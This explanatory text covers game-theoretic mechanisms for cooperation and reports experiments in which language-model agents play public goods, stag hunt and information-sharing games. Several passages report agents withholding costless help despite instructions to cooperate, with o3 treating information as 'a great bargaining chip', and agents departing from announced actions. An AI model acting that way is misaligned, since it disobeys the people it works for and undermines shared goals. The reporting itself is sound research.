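### A mediator that acts for people

The mediators in correlated equilibria only recommend actions, and a selfish player in the public goods dilemma ignores any recommendation to contribute. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) study mediators that can also act on behalf of anyone who delegates to them. These mediators follow a rule fixed in advance and can't force anyone to take part.

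In the four-player game, the mediator could announce this rule:

*If all four players delegate to me, I will give everyone's tokens. Otherwise, I will keep the tokens of those who did.*

A player who delegates gets 16 if all the others delegate too. If any of them doesn't, the mediator keeps the tokens on the player's behalf, as a selfish player would have done. So delegating is never worse than keeping the tokens oneself, and is better when all the others delegate. Unlike in a stag hunt, a player who trusts the mediator doesn't need to trust the other players.

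Players can't gain by leaving as a group, either. If two leave, the mediator keeps the others' tokens, and the two who left can get at most 10 each. If three leave and all give, they get 12 each, which is still less than 16. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that mediators can protect against groups of defectors in this way in many other settings.

It is still an equilibrium for nobody to delegate, because one person who delegates alone changes nothing. A small bonus for anyone who delegates when others don't, like the one in Tabarrok's contract, would remove this equilibrium, but someone would have to promise the money.

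The rule resembles the program that gives only if it finds three copies of itself, except that the players don't have to read one another's code. Tewolde and colleagues mention traffic as an application. Drivers who let a navigation system choose their routes are delegating to it, and the system can then coordinate their routes.

### Paying each other to contribute

Players can also change the payoffs by promising each other money. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, ask which promises people would make if a court enforced them all.

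In their example, two people, here called Eva and Leo, can each contribute one unit of a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. It seems that they could solve the problem if each promised the other 2 for contributing. The table shows Eva's payoff first:

| | No promises | Each promises 2 | Eva changes her promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
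| Only Eva contributes | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Only Leo contributes | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither contributes | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With both promises in place, neither person can lose by contributing. But Eva can do better with a different promise. In the last column, Leo still offers her 2, while she offers him 1.1 for each unit that *either* of them contributes. If she contributes, she has to pay him for her own unit as well, so she now prefers not to contribute. Leo knows this and contributes alone, because he then gets 0.1 instead of nothing. Eva gets 2.9 instead of 2, but their total falls from 4 to 3.

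Leo has the same temptation, so the promises that looked helpful are not an equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie prove that no equilibrium of this example is efficient, even though everyone knows all the payoffs, and promises are free to make and fully binding. The failure depends on the payoffs. If each player got 3 when both contributed and 1 when neither did, and a lone contributor got 0 while the other got 4, promises could support cooperation.

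These promises also work better in larger groups. In the four-player game, Ana could promise to pay each of the others 100 tokens if she keeps hers. In a two-player game, the other player could cancel this penalty by promising to pay the money back. With four players, anyone who wanted to cancel it would have to pay Ana 300 tokens while receiving only 100 from her. If all four make such promises, giving is best for each of them, and if anyone refuses, they can all go back to keeping. Jackson and Wilkie prove that, with three or more players, promises can support any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some equilibrium of the original game. Two players can also do this if a third party with no stake in the game holds a deposit. The result assumes that players act alone, because three players who cooperated against the fourth could still cancel that player's promises.

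### Promises in small steps

Schelling suggested that people who will deal with each other only once can imitate a longer relationship by dividing the deal into parts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of the black hamlet, a fish that carries both eggs and sperm. Eggs take more resources to produce. A mating pair take turns laying a few eggs and fertilising the other's, so a fish that stops laying loses the chance to fertilise more. The Academy also describes a two-player model by Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in which taking turns to contribute often produces much more of a public good than a single round does, though reaching the fully efficient amount requires strong further assumptions.

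Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, fix the failure that Jackson and Wilkie found by having players commit to side payments gradually. Players make binding promises of small amounts over several rounds, and the process continues only if everyone agrees. When it stops, the promises made so far stay in force.

One of their examples is like two firms deciding whether to switch to a new standard. Neither gains or loses if both keep the old one. If both switch, firm A gains 10 and firm B loses 3, and if only one switches, each loses 2. Together they would gain 7 by switching, so A should be able to compensate B. But if A can make a single promise that B can't reject, it has no reason to promise more than about 1. That cuts B's loss from a joint switch to 2, the same as B would lose by staying behind alone. Both switching is then an equilibrium,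 even though it leaves B worse off than if both had kept the old standard.

In the gradual version, A makes six promises of 1 each, one after another, and then both firms switch. A ends with 4 and B with 3. If A promises less than agreed at any step, B ends the process and both firms stay with the old standard. This threat is credible because, after one small promise, staying is still best if the other firm stays.

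Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases, a method like this can reach any division of the largest possible total that leaves everyone better off than in the original equilibrium. The players still have to agree on a division, and bad equilibria can remain. But these can't be much worse than the original ones, because anyone can stop the process after the first small promise.

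### One theorem and the people it asks players to trust

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers several of these methods. It applies to any game with a combination of actions that every player prefers to one of the game's Nash equilibria. The players can reach the better payoffs in an equilibrium with credible threats if they can repeat the game, see one another's records, delegate to a mediator, or sign a contract with side payments. With repetition or records, the continuation probability must be high enough. In each case of the proof, the players follow the better plan and return to the original equilibrium if anyone departs from it.

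In the version with records, players meet new partners each round but can see what those partners did before. The theorem requires the records to cover those partners' past partners too. Otherwise, a player who sees that someone once kept their tokens can't tell whether that person was free-riding or punishing a free-rider.

The theorem shows only that a good equilibrium exists. In social dilemmas like the token game, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to defect in every round, refuse to delegate and reject every contract. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments with language models, some methods worked much better than others, even though the theorem covers them all.

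The methods also make different demands on the people who use them:

| Method | Whom the players must trust | What someone must be able to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | One another, to carry out the threat | Who contributed, at least when members pool what they saw |
| Records | Whoever keeps the records | Past actions, and whom each player faced |
| Fines | Members, to pay for punishing | Who contributed and, if members are selfish, who punished |
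| Assurance contract | Whoever holds or enforces the pledges | How many people signed |
| Dominant assurance contract | The organiser, to build the project or pay the bonus | How many people signed |
| Delegation | The mediator, to follow its announced rule | Who delegated |
| Side payments | A court or deposit holder | All the promises, and what each player did |

Someone also has to provide the court, the records or the mediator. These can benefit every member, including those who did nothing to set them up, so they are often public goods too. They may still be easier to provide than the original good, because one trusted organiser may be enough and Tabarrok's organiser could make a profit.

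## What groups of language-model agents do

Researchers have also run these games with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a typical experiment, each player is a separate copy of a model, which receives the rules and the history of play as text and replies with an action. Researchers call a model that makes decisions this way an agent.

The prompt, the text a model receives, may also tell it to maximise its own points or the group's total, or may give it no goal. A model that free-rides after being told to maximise its own points is only following instructions. To learn about its own tendencies, researchers need to test it without a stated goal, or measure how much its behaviour changes when they change the goal.

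### Free-riding with and without a stated goal

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave their agents no goal. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, every agent first chose between two groups, each with its own common pool. In one group, members got 20 extra tokens that they could keep or use to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gave another member 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment.

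The experiments ran between January and March 2025. The last five rows of the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer:

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
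| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

In the 2006 experiment that this one imitates, people gave 18.3 tokens on average. Every reasoning model gave less than every non-reasoning model, but it isn't clear that reasoning was the cause. The reasoning models all came from OpenAI, and o3-mini gave more on average when it reasoned more, although the highest reasoning setting was run only once.

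To enforce cooperation, every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people did the opposite. A reward moves a token from one member to another, so the group's total stays the same, while each punishment destroys four tokens.

By 2026, the difference between reasoning and other models had largely disappeared, at least when researchers told agents to maximise their own points. Tewolde and colleagues gave this instruction to six models in four one-off games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected, and Gemini did so with reasoning on or off. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time, though it free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

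In experiments, people cooperate in 40% to 50% of one-off prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-4o cooperated at a similar rate, while the newer models behaved like the selfish players in the theory. But the people were free to care about the other player's earnings, which the models' instructions ruled out.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, measured how much such instructions matter. They asked three models to write strategies for a public goods game, which the same models then turned into computer programs. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that was "altruistic", "prosocial" or similar, and the other half for one that was "selfish", "opportunistic" or similar. The researchers then tested each program against every possible history of what three other players might do over seven rounds. On average, the programs contributed this often:

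| Model | Asked to be altruistic | Asked to be selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |

The instructions had a large effect on all three models, but in different ways. Gemini's altruistic strategies were closest to a rule of contributing only if all three other players had just done so. The other two models' altruistic strategies were closer to contributing if at least one other player had just done so.

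### Paying a fair share at any risk

Another experiment, in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agents respond to incentives at all. It used a threshold public good in which six agents start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every agent can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, they all lose everything with a probability they know in advance.

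Each member starts with 40 units, and an equal share of the target is 20, so members who split the target equally keep 20 each. If nobody gives anything, each has 40 but may lose it all. That is worth 36 on average at a 10% risk of loss, and 4 at a 90% risk. Reaching the target therefore leaves members better off on average than giving nothing only if the risk is above 50%. At zero risk, every unit given is wasted.

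The researchers tested five models that companies might plausibly use to run many agents at once. Each model played with copies of itself. The ordinary prompt mentioned no personal goal, but it said that the group "must" reach the target. Another version used neutral wording and added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered. The average totals given by each agent were:

| Model | No goal stated, no risk | No goal stated, 10% or 90% risk | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
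|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Without a stated goal, four of the five models gave about as much when there was no risk as when there was. Concern for others can't explain this, because at zero risk the contributions helped nobody. Neutral wording alone made little difference, so the words "must" and "disaster" were not the main cause. Telling the agents that only their own payoff mattered stopped most of the wasted contributions at zero risk, except with Grok. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

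The behaviour of Claude and Gemini at low risk isn't necessarily a mistake, because a very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid even a 10% risk of losing everything. The researchers also asked the models, in separate calls that stated no personal goal, which strategy paid more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, though their contributions hardly did. A model's ability to explain a game is therefore weak evidence of how it will play.

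People respond more to the risk than Gemini does. In the original experiment, which had the same rules, half the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. Gemini's groups reached it every time at every risk level, which is a better result than the human groups had at high risk and a worse one at low risk.

Groups of Qwen agents almost never reached the target. The agents typically gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, but nearly all gave nothing in the last. Stopping then doesn't make sense here even for a selfish player, though it does in the ordinary token game. If the risk is 90% and the other five agents each give 2 units in the last round, the sixth keeps 20 units by doing the same. If it gives nothing, it has a 90% chance of losing its remaining 22 units, so it keeps only 2.2 on average.

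This habit also hurt other models. Groups of six Gemini agents never failed, but when Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Gemini's agents gave exactly their share, which left no margin for a partner who stopped early. Groups of Claude agents gave slightly more than necessary, so they could absorb the shortfall. A spare contributor gives the same protection to a group that has named exactly who must help.

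### Agents that withhold free help

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents that had no reason to free-ride. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks for 20 rounds, and each task needed four pieces of information that were mostly held by other agents. Agents could request a piece from any agent that had it. The sender lost nothing by sharing it and kept a copy. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

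A simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed about 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, while its weaker relative o3-mini managed 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. These are the results for six of the eight models, as a share of the program's score:

| Model | Agents do everything | Requests are automatic | Sending is automatic |
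|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The first three models did very well once they no longer had to decide whether to help. The private notes of o3 and GPT-5-mini suggest that they treated the exchange as a negotiation. In one note, o3 wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". About 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of the notes from Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

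Something besides unwillingness to help may also explain the results. Automatic requests should not make willing agents less productive, but o3-mini, which had answered 95% of requests in ordinary play, saw its result fall from 50% to 17%. It may have received more automatic requests than it could handle, or it may have responded differently when asked for every missing piece.

A purely selfish agent has no direct reason to send information or to withhold it, and over 20 rounds it might gain by trading it. Withholding is therefore compatible with selfishness, but not with the instruction these agents received. They had the shared goal that team reasoning requires, but several didn't go on to do their own part in achieving it.

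When the researchers also instructed agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks at once, GPT-5-mini's output doubled and o3's rose by 83%. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, but that was still only about half of the simple program's.

### One-word messages in a stag hunt

Talk should help more when agents doubt each other than when they are tempted to free-ride. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested talk in the four-player stag hunt from the earlier example, where a player who joins scores 10 if everyone joins and 0 otherwise, and a player who stays out always scores 3. The players were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, each told to maximise its own score.

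Without messages, no agent joined except in groups made up of two pairs of related models, where agents joined 52% of the time. When each agent could first send the others a single word, agents in those groups always joined, and 96.7% of choices in the other groups were to join. Most agents that cooperated sent the word "stag".

The abstract of the conference version, published by Madmoun and Lahlou (2026) under the same title, gives 48.3% instead of 96.7%. The version with the higher figure doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure may come from counting messages as choices not to join. Each round had two steps, a message and an action, so this would halve the rate, and 48.3 is almost exactly half of 96.7. This explanation is only a guess, but in a later experiment with the same four models and the same game, agents with one-word messages joined 89% of the time, which supports the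 higher figure.

The messages may not explain all of the improvement, because the prompt also told agents that the word they chose should help them coordinate with the others. Agents without messages received no such advice. Still, the result is consistent with theory and with human behaviour. A player who stays out gets 3 whatever the others do, so nobody gains by lying. In Cooper and colleagues' two-player stag hunt with this feature, messages from both players raised joint success from 0% to 90%.

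Madmoun and Lahlou also let agents send messages in a ten-round, four-player public goods game with 20 tokens per round, a multiplier of 1.6 and the option to pay to punish other players. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the tokens, but average total earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens. They conclude that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

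The two totals may not be comparable, though, because they may cover different numbers of rounds. In another version, with a multiplier of 4, agents that could send messages gave everything and reportedly earned 480 tokens each. Four players who give everything under those rules earn 80 tokens each per round, so 480 is the total for six rounds, not ten. If the games with messages and a multiplier of 1.6 also lasted only six rounds, messages raised earnings from about 18 tokens per round to 21.

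With a multiplier of 4, each token given returns exactly one token to the giver, so the giver loses nothing and this version doesn't really test free-riding either. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview gave nothing when they couldn't exchange messages and everything when they could. o3 behaved similarly in the information-sharing experiment, where it did not help by default even though it would have lost nothing by helping.

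### When one agent breaks its word

The later stag hunt experiment comes from El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*. They programmed one of the four agents to say "stag" in each of five rounds and always stay out. Since everyone has to join, this guaranteed that the group would fail. The experiment could only show how the other three agents would react:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
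|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others who joined, no programmed defector | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Others who joined, one programmed defector | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |

Their trust in round one was reasonable, and so was the sharp drop afterwards. Joining in later rounds, after the same agent had broken its word several times, is harder to justify. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stayed out permanently after the first betrayal and averaged 2.4 points per round. Llama and Qwen usually kept joining and averaged 0.5.

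El Mir and colleagues describe these as two stable types of model, but GPT-4o did not consistently fit either. In groups of four, it stayed out for good in all 27 games in which it wasn't the programmed defector, but in groups of five and six, it did so in only 10 of 27. The other members also differed, so the change may be due to either the group's size or its other members.

In another test, the programmed agent kept its word half the time. Joining was worthwhile for an agent that was at least 77% confident that each of the other two would join. If all three had kept joining, each would have averaged 5 points a round. But by the fifth round, only 48% of their choices were to join. They averaged 2.4 points, less than the 3 they would have earned by always staying out.

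### Telling agents what they cannot hear

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages agents could see, without any programmed defector. In a ring, each agent saw the words of two neighbours but not those of the fourth player. In a star, one agent saw everything and the others saw only that agent's word. Some agents learned about the limits from the prompt and others did not. The share of rounds in which all four joined was:

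| | All messages visible | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt describes who sees what | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Prompt does not mention it | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The missing messages alone therefore can't explain the collapse. The results for informed agents fit the theory of common knowledge. As with the four tenants around a courtyard, an agent in a ring that hears "stag" from both neighbours still knows that neither of them has heard from everyone. To join, it has to be confident that all the others will join anyway. Not knowing about the limit helped the other agents here, because it gave them no such reason to doubt the group.

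But the prompt that didn't mention the limits also left out the number of players, so agents couldn't tell that a message was missing. Even when everyone could see every message, success was 70% with one prompt and 100% with the other, so the wording itself affected success. A clearer test would tell agents that there were four players but not that they might miss some messages.

### Promises that someone else made

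In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often models depart from an announced action. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played six one-off games, including a public goods game, a volunteer's dilemma and a weakest-link game. On average, the models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios.

The researchers assigned the announcements and told a single model what it and the other players had supposedly announced, so this doesn't mean that the models broke their own promises more than half the time. The tests covered every combination of announcements, including ones that no sensible group would make. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, everyone might have announced that they would not volunteer. A model that then volunteers departs from its announcement but rescues the group. In the public goods game, by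 contrast, a departure that benefits the model always harms the group.

In games with two actions, the models departed from the announced action more than 70% of the time when doing so was profitable. People can be just as unreliable. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma in Barcelona, 64 of the 71 people who announced that they would cooperate did not. Vanberg's experiment suggests that people feel more bound by promises they made themselves, so assigned announcements are a weak test of whether people or models keep their word. In most cases, the models' written reasoning didn't acknowledge the departure, which is less surprising when the model had no part in making the announcement.

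### Agreements that change the game

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, records of past behaviour, mediators and contracts can all support cooperation between selfish players. They also tested how well six models used each one when again told to maximise their own points. The repeated games had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, well above the 50% needed to support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and in their public goods game.

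Each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and the agents then voted on the proposals. The winning mediator or contract still applied only to agents that chose to use it. Under a contract, players paid each other according to what they did.

The table averages the results of the four games. Zero means that the agents earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% that they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the result after selection for the models that earned most:

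| | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 7% | 2% |
| Records that include partners' past partners | 23% | – |
| Records of partners' own games only | 32% | – |
| Repetition with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Repetition and mediators could be in the opposite order, given the uncertainty, but the gap between contracts and records is clear. Contracts depend least on what an agent expects the others to do. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as free-riding in every case, and sometimes better. One good proposal was often enough, because the agents could all vote for it and then accept it. Under repetition, an agent must expect the others to cooperate and to respond if it defects.

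Some models failed even when the better choice was simple. Delegating to a well-designed mediator is never worse than defecting alone, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often did not delegate. In some cases, GPT-4o identified the best action but chose at random to remain unpredictable.

Records of players' past actions worked worst, and adding more information made them slightly less effective, although in theory players need to know whom a past partner was facing. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the longer histories may have been harder for the models to process. People also tend to judge others by simple records of their actions.

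The agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Partners had no record only in the first round, so the difference may reflect a decline in cooperation after that round, as happens in many human groups, rather than a tendency to penalise cooperative partners.

Making the game likely to last longer didn't increase cooperation either. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the continuation probability from 70% to 90% made no clear difference to cooperation between fixed partners. This is consistent with theory, since cooperation is already possible at 70%. But when agents changed partners and had records of past play, they cooperated less in games that were likely to last longer, which is harder to explain.

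### When users copy the agents that earn most

People who use these agents may switch to whichever model earns them the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal numbers of each model and repeatedly increasing the share of those that earned more than average. With no way to enforce cooperation, the few cooperative agents disappeared, and the group's gain fell from 7% to 2% of what was possible. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection removed the models that used them badly, and the group achieved nearly all the possible gain. The simulation included only these six models, so it doesn't show whether these arrangements would still work against an agent designed to exploit them.

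Willis and colleagues simulated a population of 512 users without any of these arrangements. Users copied the models and instructions of others who earned more. The agents played for 20 rounds at a time in groups of 4 or 64, and the results, on a scale from the worst possible total to the best, were:

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 65% | 4% |
| Threshold public good | 57% | 23% |
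| Shared resource that can run out | 91% | 15% |

In the groups of 64, most users ended up with selfish instructions in all three games, which agrees with Olson's view of large groups. In the public goods game, the multiplier was 2 for both group sizes, so a contributor got back half of each unit in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64. Altruistic strategies also had a better chance to spread in small groups, because some of these groups contained only altruistic agents by chance, and those agents earned enough for others to copy them.

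Which model selection favours also depends on how many people a user compares results with. Huynh and colleagues kept their groups at six agents and varied the size of the population from which users copied. When the population was a single group, selection favoured Qwen, which gave the least. Groups facing a 90% risk reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when chance decided which model every agent used. In a population of 30, with agents playing in randomly mixed groups, selection favoured Gemini when the risk was 50% or 90%.

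Members of a group succeed or fail together, so whoever gives less always earns more than the others, unless they all lose everything. A user who looks only at that group will copy the free-rider, but one who can also see other groups may notice that agents who contribute their share often end up with more, because their groups succeed.
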